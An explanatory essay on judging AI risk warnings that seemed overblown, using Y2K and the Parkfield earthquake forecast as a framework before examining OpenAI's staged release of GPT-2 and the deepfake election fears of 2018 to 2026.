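# How the public and press responded to AI risk warnings that seemed overblown

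## How to judge a warning that did not come true

Since 2019, AI companies, researchers and public officials have issued prominent warnings about AI. OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, at first withheld a text generator called GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Others expected deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, video or sound showing things that did not happen) to disrupt elections, and later expected chatbots to flood the public with falsehoods. Leading scientists and executives warned that AI could cause human extinction. A warning in 2026 concerned a model that could hack critical software. Critics have called all of these warnings exaggerated, and some have concluded that the people who issue them repeatedly raise false alarms.

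Here, a warning is a public statement that an AI system or trend may cause a specific harm, with or without a probability or a date. A false alarm is a warning whose harm did not occur in the period it covered. The term does not imply that anyone lied, and *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on hazard warnings, uses it in the same neutral way. People who forecast storms, earthquakes and computer failures have dealt with false alarms for much longer than AI researchers have, and most of the tools for judging them come from those fields.

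### Fixing the claim

Nobody can judge a forecast whose terms keep changing, so the first step is to write down who made it, what harm they named, how probable they said it was, and by what date. Few warnings include all of this, but one earthquake forecast did. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (1985), the seismologists Bakun and Lindh predicted that the next moderate earthquake on a stretch of the San Andreas fault would come before 1993. *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993) gives the predicted magnitude as 5.5 to 6 and the confidence as 95%. *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993) explains that the deadline was wrong because the calculation allowed for an earthquake before 1985, even though none had occurred by then. A correct 95% deadline would have fallen in October 1991.

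Most public warnings are far less precise. In June 1998 Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's committee on the year 2000 computer bug ("Y2K"), said he did not know whether it would prove "a bump in the road" or set off a worldwide recession, a remark reproduced in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. He gave no probability, so almost any outcome would have fitted what he said. By March 1999 his committee was more definite. It expected a bump in the road for Americans, no long breakdown of essential services, and worse trouble abroad, according to the summary in Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Other people were predicting the end of the world as we know it. Anyone who remembers Y2K as a failed prophecy of collapse is remembering their prediction, and the Senate committee should not be blamed for it. Similarly, if an editor changes "could" to "will" in a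 headline, the speaker is not responsible for the new claim.

### Five verdicts

Once the claim is written down, a reader can give it one of five verdicts: wrong, early, mitigated, borne out or unresolved. Hansen and Tickner did something similar for health and environmental scares in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 cases that critics had called needless alarms and checked each against later science.

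A warning is wrong if the harm was not coming. Hansen and Tickner put the American swine flu scare of 1976 in this category because the authorities acted against a danger that turned out not to be real. Their precautions caused some deaths.

A warning was early if the harm came later than the speaker said it would. The earthquake forecast for Parkfield had not come by the end of 1993, but one of magnitude 6.0 struck in September 2004. According to *Comparison with the forecast*, from California's seismic network (CISN), it matched the forecast in place and size but not in time. Jackson and Kagan (2006) argued in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* that a simple chance model would have predicted such an earthquake anyway, which leaves the forecasters little credit for one that came eleven years late. Warnings should be called early only sparingly,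 because someone who gave no deadline can always say that the harm has not come yet.

A warning is borne out if the harm it predicted occurred, as happened with acid rain. Critics had listed acid rain among baseless scares, but a US government assessment in 1996 found that sulphur and nitrogen from the air had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern states. Most forests showed no known damage at that time, so "borne out" fits the claim that acid rain harms some forests better than the claim that it harms forests in general. A claim is unresolved if nobody can yet judge it. Whether mobile phones cause brain tumours was unresolved when Hansen and Tickner wrote, because studies of short-term use were reassuring but too few studies covered more than ten years of use.

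Of the 88 supposed false alarms that Hansen and Tickner examined, about a third turned out to be real risks, another third were still unresolved, and only four were genuine false alarms. They counted a case as genuine only if a government had regulated the supposed danger and the later evidence of safety was strong. Their four therefore exclude the false claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism. Their tally is good evidence that critics dismiss warnings as false alarms too readily, but it is much too low as a count of mistaken warnings.

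### Mitigated or wrong: the year 2000 bug

The remaining verdict, mitigated, means that action prevented the harm. It is the hardest to establish, because a warning that leads people to prevent a harm will look mistaken when the harm never appears. This is called the prevention paradox (epidemiologists use the same name for a different idea), and its standard example is the year 2000 bug. To save costly storage, programmers had written years with two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900 and get ages, expiry dates and interest payments wrong. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American government and business spending on repairs at about $100 billion. The failures on 1 January 2000 were mostly minor, such as jammed bus ticket machines in Australia. By 6 January the columnist Rankin, in *Y2K* (2000), was already answering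 people who held that computer consultants had made up the problem.

Bennett's committee concluded that the spending had been necessary. The Australian economist Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concluded that most of it had been wasted and that, except in a few critical systems, people should have fixed faults as they appeared. The software engineer Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, defended the repairs. Neither man was new to the question. Quiggin had argued the sceptics' case in print in 1999, and Thomas had led the international Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche. But between them they showed what kinds of evidence can help distinguish "mitigated" from "wrong" in any field: a comparison with a place or period that lacked the countermeasure, a record of harms stopped in time, and a trial with the protection removed.

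Quiggin compared places that spent heavily on Y2K repairs with places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe ignored the problem, as did many small firms everywhere. All of them came through about as well as the countries that had spent heavily. The Senate committee admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising" and suggested, among other reasons, that it had underestimated a rush of repairs in the last two months of 1999. Italy also did more than its late start suggests. Thomas cites estimates that it spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or about $97 per telephone line, against $195 in the United States. And software companies sent their patches worldwide, as The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out, so even people who did nothing got some protection from other people's work. Quiggin replies that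 if latecomers could borrow the fixes so cheaply, Australia should have been a latecomer too. That is a strong argument about the cost of the repairs, but it leaves open whether the bug would have done harm if nobody had made any.

Many Y2K faults were caught in time. Thomas reports that a tenth of Visa's card terminals could not handle cards expiring after 1999, and that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would have failed to fire. But finding such faults does not show that they would have led to disasters. In surveys before the date change, over 70% of American companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Quiggin takes this as proof that it worked to fix systems only after they failed.

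The trials are harder to explain away. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system let nobody in or out. A Swedish nuclear operator tried the same thing in 1998, and the reactor's computers shut it down. That was disruptive, but a reactor should shut down when its computers malfunction. Something like an accidental trial took place in nine British hospitals, where a pathology system went into 2000 with a date fault. It miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results in screening for Down's syndrome. Fixing systems only after they fail depends on someone detecting the failure, and in this case staff learned of it only after a health visitor noticed an unusual number of affected births.

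Y2K therefore needs more than one verdict. Repairs mitigated the problem in many payment, record-keeping and control systems. The fear that chips in lifts, pumps and power stations would fail together was mostly wrong. In late 1998 analysts expected 2 to 3% of such chips to fail, but a year later testing put the figure at 0.001%. Thomas himself grants that suppliers, consultants and headline writers exaggerated the threat. Whether the repairs were worth their full price is unresolved because, as Quiggin complained, no government seriously evaluated them afterwards. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, Quiggin found that "no one much has changed their mind".

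He had also seen the problem with the prevention paradox. An official who pressed for repairs in 1998 could hardly be proved wrong, because if nothing broke, the official could credit the repairs. Anyone whose warning does not come true can likewise claim that precautions prevented the harm. OpenAI could say this about GPT-2, which it released in stages while watching for misuse. Such a claim is credible only when supported by some evidence of the kinds described above.

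### What a quiet year is worth

The Y2K warnings concerned a single date, while many AI warnings describe a risk that continues from year to year. Judging these warnings requires deciding how much each uneventful year should count against the person who gave them.

Suppose a forecaster gives some harm a 10% chance each year, while a rival model of the world gives it 1%. A year passes and nothing happens. The forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 0.90, and the rival model had given it 0.99. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, an observer should multiply the odds in the forecaster's favour by the ratio of the two:

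0.90 / 0.99 ≈ 0.91

Suppose one forecaster gives a harm a 10% chance of happening each year and another gives it 1%. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the first forecaster is right should be 48% confident after a year without the harm, because that year multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. Five such years, if independent, multiply the odds by about 0.62 and lower the reader's confidence to 38%. That is some evidence against the first forecaster, but far from a refutation. Even if 10% was exactly right, there was a 59% chance that five years would pass without the harm. A single occurrence would multiply the odds by 0.10/0.01, or ten, which would more than reverse the decline.

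A quiet year counts much more heavily against a confident forecast. If the forecaster had said 95%, one quiet year would multiply the odds by 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05, and lower an observer's confidence in the forecaster from 50% to 5%. It would take about 31 quiet years to lower confidence in the 10% forecaster that far. The Parkfield forecast was also confident. Compared with the assumption that such earthquakes strike at random about once in 22 years, the average since 1857, the quiet window from 1985 to 1993 multiplies the odds on the forecast by about 0.07.

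This calculation assumes that the years are independent. If all five were quiet for the same reason, such as criminals not yet having taken up a new tool, they count for little more than one quiet year. Precautions can also change the result. If 10% was the risk without action, and people then took steps that cut it to 1%, both sides would have considered a quiet year equally likely. The ratio is then 1, and the quiet year is not evidence for either side.

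### Why a good warning system gives false alarms

It can be right to warn of something that will probably not happen. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) uses Aesop's shepherd boy to show why. Let C be the cost to the villagers of running up the hill, L the loss if a wolf reaches the sheep, and p the probability that there is a wolf.

| | No wolf | Wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Villagers run | C | C |
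| Villagers stay | 0 | L |

Running costs C either way. Staying costs L with probability p, so pL on average. Running is the cheaper choice when C is less than pL, that is, when

p > C/L

Roulston and Smith value an hour's work by six villagers at $60 and three sheep at $600, so a shout is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 10%. Ten shouts at exactly 10% would cost $600 in lost work and, on average, prevent one $600 loss and raise nine false alarms. A boy who shouted only when he was certain would raise no false alarms but would lose more sheep.

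The rule assumes that running always saves the flock, that the boy judges p well, and that he and the villagers have the same stakes. In practice, someone who owns sheep will want to shout sooner than neighbours who only do the running. The rule also uses averages, which suit losses that a village can recover from. Where one bad year could be ruinous, it is better to consider the variance of losses as well as their average, as Stephenson (2025) does in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*.

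Above all, the rule leaves out lost credibility. In the fable, the villagers stop coming. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that fewer people respond when warnings are issued at lower probabilities. In their simplest version, the share of people who respond equals the warning threshold t, all forecast probabilities are equally common, and precaution costs almost nothing. The benefit is proportional to t(1 − t²), where t is the share of people who act and 1 − t² is the share of the expected harm that the warnings cover. This benefit is greatest at t = 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the rule alone would put the threshold near zero. The UK Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. Roulston and Smith chose their response curve for convenience and say that the real one is poorly understood. It has to be estimated from research on how people react to repeated false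 alarms. They recommend publishing the probability and letting each user decide.

Credibility also includes both belief that the harm is likely and trust that the person or company warning of it is honest and competent. *False Alarms and Near Misses* similarly distinguishes between trust in a message and trust in the messenger. The two can move in opposite directions, as when someone grows more afraid of AI but decides that the companies describing the danger are talking up their products. Distrust can also spread to people who had no part in the original warning. Thomas complains that people now use Y2K as an argument for ignoring experts on climate change, who had nothing to do with it.

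## GPT-2 and the first staged release, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a little-known research lab in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 and declined to publish the full version. Newspapers reported that OpenAI thought it too dangerous to release. Nine months later OpenAI published the full version, having found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the smaller versions it had already released. Critics have cited the episode ever since as the classic AI false alarm.

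### What the model could do

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. It wrote by repeatedly adding a likely next word. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had shared and other users had voted up. The method was much the same as for its predecessor, GPT, but the full version of GPT-2 was more than ten times as large, with 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

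The results startled even people who built such programs. When OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-2 two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a plausible news story featuring an invented biologist, Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, recalled in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that in late 2016 he had searched the output of his own dialogue program for a single sentence that made sense in context. But the unicorn story was the best of several attempts. OpenAI wrote that about half of the samples were reasonable on familiar topics, such as Brexit. On technical subjects the model could do badly, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

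### From the announcement to the headlines

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed four harmful uses it could "imagine" for such models: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). Because of concerns about "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", OpenAI published only a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model, its training data and its training code.

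The announcement gave no probability or date for any of these harms. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some other researchers could rebuild and publish the model, but hoped the decision would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do about such systems.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 did not include the phrase "too dangerous to release". The Next Web, a technology news site, described how reporters came to use it. OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, on the condition that they not publish before a set time, so a cluster of stories appeared on the same day. About half of the email was about GPT-2 and the rest was about the ethics of releasing AI models in general, and many headline writers conflated the two. OpenAI's representatives later explained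 that they had not known the model was dangerous but had been unsure it was safe, and that they were more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

The Independent's headline went only slightly further than OpenAI had. Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, opened with the same claim as the headline, but every quotation from OpenAI later in the story is milder. The paraphrase is not absurd, since a lab that withholds a model for fear of misuse evidently thinks releasing it would be too risky for the moment, but it left out OpenAI's doubt. Other outlets kept using the claim. When OpenAI released the full model in November, The Verge's headline described it as the AI that OpenAI had said was too dangerous to share, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous* (2019) repeated the wording.

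### Four releases in nine months

In May 2019 OpenAI began calling its plan a "staged release". It would publish the model in steps, from the smallest version to the largest, and watch for misuse between steps.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | About 250,000 samples of text per model and setting, and a first analysis of how to detect them |
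| August | 774 million | Early results from partners and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A trained detector |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older accounts have different figures.)

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each version, how much human help that took, whether anyone was already misusing the model, and how soon other groups would build their own. It concluded that many groups could already train something like the 355-million-parameter version, so there was little point in withholding it. It also gave the larger versions to outside partners, four of which it named in August. Cornell University studied whether the text fooled readers, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied uses by extremists, the University of Oregon looked for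 bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still worked after the model was retrained on a specialised subject.

The Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, while 83% said the same of real New York Times articles. But a person had selected the articles from the model's output, as a propagandist would, so the experiment is better evidence that GPT-2 could help a propagandist than that it could replace one. The fear of deception "at scale" depended largely on the model replacing people.

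By November, Cornell had credibility scores for three versions of GPT-2. Readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version's 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version's 6.07. OpenAI treated the small gain between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning is sensible if the only question is how much harm the next release would add, but a lab that takes small enough steps can find each one harmless compared with the one before.

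Researchers at Middlebury trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it then produced propaganda for each ideology. They showed that extremists could use GPT-2 this way, but not that any had done so.

OpenAI also built a detector that identified text from the full model about 95% of the time, but warned that it was not accurate enough to use alone. If 100 out of 10,000 articles are machine-written and the detector is wrong about 5% of articles of either kind, it will correctly flag 95 machine-written articles and wrongly flag 495 human ones. About five out of six flagged articles will therefore be human-written. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, a detector would wrongly flag only about ten of the human articles. OpenAI found that text from larger models was harder to detect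 and expected the problem to grow. It also acknowledged that publishing the detector would help people who wanted to evade it.

In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse so far. It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

### Was it a publicity stunt?

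Many researchers criticised OpenAI within days of the announcement. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote the next day that they had two complaints. They thought that GPT-2 was nothing special, mainly a larger copy of an earlier model, and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to attract media attention. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked on Twitter that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked, "Should we stop making babies then?" The language researcher Matt Gardner objected that journalists had seen the large model in action before any outside researcher he knew of, and thought OpenAI had deliberately hyped the story. Critics later coined the word "criti-hype" for warnings that advertise a technology by accepting its makers' claims about its power.

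OpenAI did want attention, for the idea of withholding research as well as for itself. For his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed staff who had taken part in the decision. One senior member, whom he calls Cameron, said they withheld the model partly because people might misuse it and partly as "a symbolic thing". They expected much more capable models within a few years and wanted AI researchers to get used to not publishing everything. They were also in a hurry, because in January 2019 Google researchers had mentioned realistic long articles as an exciting application of a similar model. That made Cameron think OpenAI should frame the subject before others did.

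Cameron's account supports part of the critics' charge, since the announcement was partly a public gesture, but it does not show that the concern was insincere. The same interviewee remembered colleagues urging OpenAI, months before there was any publicity to gain, not to release the model before the American elections of November 2018. Lowe, who knew many of the people involved, found their stated motives easy to believe but admitted that outsiders had to take them on trust.

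Shevlane also offers a good explanation of why the charge was so hard to dispel. To justify withholding a model, a lab has to argue that the model can do something new, because there is no point in withholding what everyone already has. But researchers compete for credit for new capabilities, so they will hear any warning of this kind as a boast, whatever its author intended.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, rejected both complaints. He wrote that academics care about new methods while the public cares about what a technology can do, and that every layperson he had spoken to was stunned. He compared the delay to a custom in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw warns the people affected before publishing the details. Yet he could not decide whether OpenAI should release the model. He estimated that rebuilding it would cost about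 $50,000 in computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford this, but many of the people defending against it could not, so withholding the model might hold back the defenders more than the attackers.

Like the researchers, the press was inconsistent. Writing about the February headlines, The Next Web called GPT-2 "Impressive, not terrifying" and complained that such coverage distorted the public's view of AI. By about August, when anyone could try a larger version, the same site ran *This AI-powered text generator is the scariest thing I've ever seen*, whose writer was "terrified of GPT-2" because of what "evil humans" would do with it. The site's earlier claim that the public probably still believed the headlines was a guess, since it cited no survey. The episode is therefore much better evidence of how researchers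 and journalists reacted than of what other people thought.

### The students who rebuilt it

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent master's students at Brown University, published their own version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and collected their own web pages following OpenAI's description. The computing would have cost about $50,000, as Howard had predicted, but Google supplied it free. On most of the standard tests, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

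They released it to show that OpenAI's strategy could not work, since if two beginners could rebuild GPT-2, many others could too. They also thought that large language models were the best tools for recognising text from such models. Cohen told MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding GPT-2 was slowing research on countermeasures more than it was preventing copying. OpenAI's own detector suggests that he was only partly right. OpenAI built it from a different language model, RoBERTa, and trained it on samples of GPT-2's writing. Other researchers could download such samples from May, so they could build similar detectors without GPT-2 itself.

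By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The software company Hugging Face, the makers of Grover and the start-up AI21 Labs all held back their larger models for a time. Shevlane calls the staged release "a partial success" and estimates that malicious people had to wait about four to seven months longer to download something like the full model. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, came to suspect that the secrecy had instead provoked people into copying the model to prove OpenAI wrong. His suspicion is hard to test because nobody knows how many groups would have copied the model if they could simply have downloaded it.

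### Did the delay prevent the harm?

The replication makes it hard to believe that OpenAI reduced the harm by withholding the model. Anyone with the necessary skill could use the students' version for more than two months before OpenAI's final release, and anyone has been able to use the original since November 2019. The availability of these models was an accidental trial, like the unrepaired hospital software in 2000. If the delay had been preventing a flood of fake articles, the flood should have followed soon after one of those dates. OpenAI's former policy director wrote in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that the misuses on OpenAI's list mostly arrived much later, with much better models.

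OpenAI did not report any attack that the delay had stopped. Its nine months of monitoring were weak evidence either way, because for most of that time few people outside OpenAI and its partners had access to the full model. The delay may have helped by giving researchers time to notice the problem and work on detection, but nobody has shown that this reduced the harm that came later.

The delay could still have been reasonable, because a small risk can justify a minor precaution, and this one set back other researchers' access to one model by only a few months. It did more harm to OpenAI's credibility.

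### Wrong about GPT-2, early about its successors

OpenAI had warned about both GPT-2 and large language models in general. In May 2019 it wrote that the full GPT-2 carried a substantially higher risk of misuse than the 355-million-parameter version. If this meant that GPT-2 would soon cause serious harm, the warning was wrong, or at least no evidence has emerged to support it. The broader warning, that people would use large language models for the four listed purposes, was more accurate. Clark wrote in June 2024 that "everything we listed here happened."

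The evidence for the four predictions varied in strength. Fake news had the best support, because OpenAI and its partners had tested whether readers believed the articles. Impersonation had the least, and Clark admitted that OpenAI had run no experiment on it. He thought this had made the warning harder for others to trust. For spam and phishing, OpenAI had found people discussing the idea but nobody carrying it out. The prediction about automated social media posts was closely related to the one about fake news. The Middlebury experiment showed that the model could imitate an extremist's style, but it did not test whether such posts would reach or persuade anyone.

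All four warnings are best described as early. The announcement set no deadline, but Clark later wrote that OpenAI had seen these harms as "imminent and significant", and that they had turned out to be further away and, so far, less significant. He had co-written the announcement, so his admission about the timing carries some weight, though "right, but too soon" is also about the most favorable judgment forecasters can make of their own predictions.

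He gave no counts of fake articles or phishing messages, and his assessment stops in mid-2024. It supports the view that the warnings were early and that the misuses arrived later, but it does not show how much damage they did in 2025 and 2026, when the models were far more capable. In 2024 he thought that "the internet still has integrity", and that the most disruptive use of language models was one OpenAI had not listed. People were filling websites with low-grade text to make money, without intending to deceive or harm anyone in particular.

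Clark also thought OpenAI had imagined the wrong culprit. Its staff had asked what an evil version of OpenAI, with plenty of money and expertise, would do. Howard had made the same assumption when he worried about foreign governments. Clark thought misuse grew instead as simple chat websites such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. If he is right, withholding the files of a model that only specialists could run was never going to make much difference. By Clark's rough estimate, the cost of training a model like GPT-2 also fell from $50,000 in 2019 to $250 five years later.

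### A rehearsal, and how people remembered it

OpenAI had always said that GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal. In August 2019 Clark told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would one day need many examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed they would have to create some. By November other organisations had published larger language models, which further weakened the case for caution, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to provide a "test case" of a complete staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own account of the experiment, came out in August and in a revised version in November. It combined the case for staged release with a discussion of the research partnerships and recommendations for other developers.

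Reactions to the staged release were mixed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that it had not been very useful for a model that was so easy to copy, but might set a good precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but questioned "all the fanfare". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) still described staged release as a method that some experts recommended and others disputed. As an example of how the method can fail, it cited the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2022 Stability AI offered it through a hosted service before publishing the model itself, and somebody leaked the model 12 days later.

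The students' work remained in use after the argument that had prompted it ended. By April 2023, people were downloading the collection of web pages the students had assembled for their copy of GPT-2 nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

In a 2025 statement of its approach to safety, OpenAI described GPT-2 as a case of too much caution. The company said it had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden leap, and had practised for that moment by treating early systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It gave GPT-2 as its example.

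Miles Brundage, another author of the 2019 announcement and later OpenAI's head of policy research, objected strongly. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported his view that nobody had based the decision on a theory of sudden leaps. He said OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which was exactly what the company now recommended under the name "iterative deployment", and that many security experts had thanked it at the time. The blogger thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that it would be a serious mistake to conclude that OpenAI had looked silly without working out exactly what was wrong with the decision.

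Clark and Brundage both signed the announcement but drew different lessons from it. Clark became warier of strict policies that rest on confident forecasts, though he still wanted governments to monitor what AI systems could do. Brundage feared that people would use GPT-2 to dismiss later warnings as alarmist unless there was "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". People did make the comparison with GPT-2 again in 2026, when Anthropic, where Clark then worked, warned about the hacking abilities of its model Claude Mythos.

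## Deepfakes and elections, 2018 to 2026

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, politicians and researchers had already been worrying about deepfakes for a year. Deepfakes got their name in late 2017 from a Reddit user who posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. The swap relied on a neural network, a program that learned one person's face from many pictures and then redrew it, frame by frame, over someone else's. The political danger seemed obvious, since the same method could make a candidate appear to say something disgraceful a few days before a vote.

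Experts warned that deepfakes could disrupt the American elections of 2018 and 2020, and they repeated the warning more loudly about the 2024 elections. The disruption did not happen either time. In 2026, American campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting ads made with AI, including realistic deepfakes of their opponents, but the ads did not seem to decide the election.

### The first warning, 2018 to 2020

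In June 2018, a group of researchers bet on whether a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet that one would. According to Political Wire (2018), quoting Wired, she would win a Manhattan cocktail if the video got more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it. Few warnings about AI have been so easy to check, because this one had a specific harm, a threshold and a deadline. No video met the terms, and Crootof lost.

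Tim Hwang, who ran a Harvard and MIT programme on the ethics of AI, pointed out in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* (2018) that deepfakes had played no part in the November 2018 midterm elections. He bet that they would make no significant appearance in 2020 either, and thought they might never become a serious threat.

The video that did cause a row that month was made without AI. The White House press secretary shared footage of the CNN reporter Jim Acosta in which someone had sped up his arm movements, making him seem more aggressive towards an intern than he had been. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* treated the clip as a sign that people could no longer take video as proof. Researchers use the term "cheap fakes" for misleading media made without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or mislabelling real footage.

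Politicians nevertheless turned their attention to the 2020 election. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in June 2019, its chairman, Adam Schiff, urged social media companies to act before viral deepfakes had "polluted the 2020 elections". The law professor Danielle Citron told the committee that deepfakes could undermine democracy "by tipping an election". After the vote, Giorgio Patrini, whose company Sensity tracked deepfakes online, said they had not really had much effect. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meme Warfare* (2021) reached the same conclusion. As an example of what had worked better, it cited a viral debate video in which a crease in Joe Biden's shirt looked like a hidden wire.

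The warning was wrong as a forecast about 2020. Citron had said only that deepfakes "could" tip an election, which one quiet election does little to refute, but Schiff had spoken as if they would pollute the 2020 election. Facebook's January 2020 ban on deceptive deepfakes may explain the lack of political deepfakes, but cheap fakes explain it at least as well, because they served the same purpose and took far less skill.

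### Where the harm fell

Deepfakes were harming people throughout this period, though the victims were rarely candidates. In 2019 Patrini's company, then called Deeptrace, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. On the websites that specialised in such videos, all the faces swapped in were women's. The warnings of 2018 were mostly wrong about who the victims would be, so anyone who judges them only by the effect of deepfakes on elections will wrongly conclude that deepfakes were harmless.

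Later, in early 2024, criminals used a deepfaked video call to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup to send them about $25 million. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, carefully distinguished this fraud from political fakes. A more realistic video helps a fraudster a lot, because he has to convince one particular person who has every reason to check, but a crude fake can be enough for a propagandist whose audience already dislikes the target.

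By 2022 some observers were reconsidering the first warning. An article reproduced by the AI Incident Database recalled scenarios from 2018, such as a fake Kim Jong-un declaring nuclear war. Sam Gregory, who directs the human-rights group WITNESS and studies deepfakes, said that "the state we're at is nowhere near that". The article suggested that the predictions might just have been early, because programs that generated pictures from written descriptions had recently become very good.

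### The second warning: "the first AI election"

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and cheap tools for cloning voices and generating pictures spread at about the same time. An unusually busy stretch of elections soon followed, in which nearly half of the world's people could vote, and commentators predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published its yearly survey of business leaders, officials and academics, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk facing the world over the next two years. The Forum said that AI was amplifying false information that "could destabilize societies". The ranking covered falsehoods of every kind, including politicians' ordinary lies, and measured how severe respondents thought the risk was. It gave no probability that AI would change any election result, though people often quote it as a failed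 prediction about deepfakes.

The public was worried too. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. Among AI researchers, 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. People can worry about something they think unlikely, but in an Elon University poll of Americans in spring 2024, 78% thought it likely that someone would abuse AI to influence the presidential election.

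The most careful version of the fear was that a deepfake could matter in a close race even if it fooled relatively few voters. Hetzner (2024), writing in Fortune, noted that Biden had won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin in 2020 by a total of just 44,000 votes. If Donald Trump had carried all three, the electoral college would have been tied.

### What happened

The case that worried people most occurred during Slovakia's parliamentary campaign in September 2023. Two days before the vote, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist. The recording was fake, and it was hard to answer because it came out during the pre-election quiet period, when Slovak law restricts campaigning. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's Smer by about five percentage points, and some foreign commentators suggested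 that a deepfake had swung the result. But Smer had led in most polls that year, and there is no good estimate of how many voters changed their vote because of the recording.

In January 2024, a fake recording appeared in Taiwan of Terry Gou, a businessman who had dropped out of the presidential race, endorsing another candidate. Microsoft attributed it to a group linked to the Chinese government and said this was the first time it had seen a state use AI-made material to try to influence a foreign election. Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing most opposed, won the presidency.

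Later that month, voters in New Hampshire got a phone call that used a clone of Biden's voice to ask them not to vote in the state's primary. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, said he had meant it as a warning about the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, fined him $6 million. Biden won the primary, and it is unclear whether the call kept anyone from voting.

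Campaigns also used AI in ways few people had predicted. In India, people used deepfakes more for trolling than for spreading false information. In Indonesia, supporters of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, used AI-generated cartoons to make him look cuddly, and he won the presidency. The cartoons were propaganda and may well have worked better than a hoax, but viewers could not have mistaken them for real recordings.

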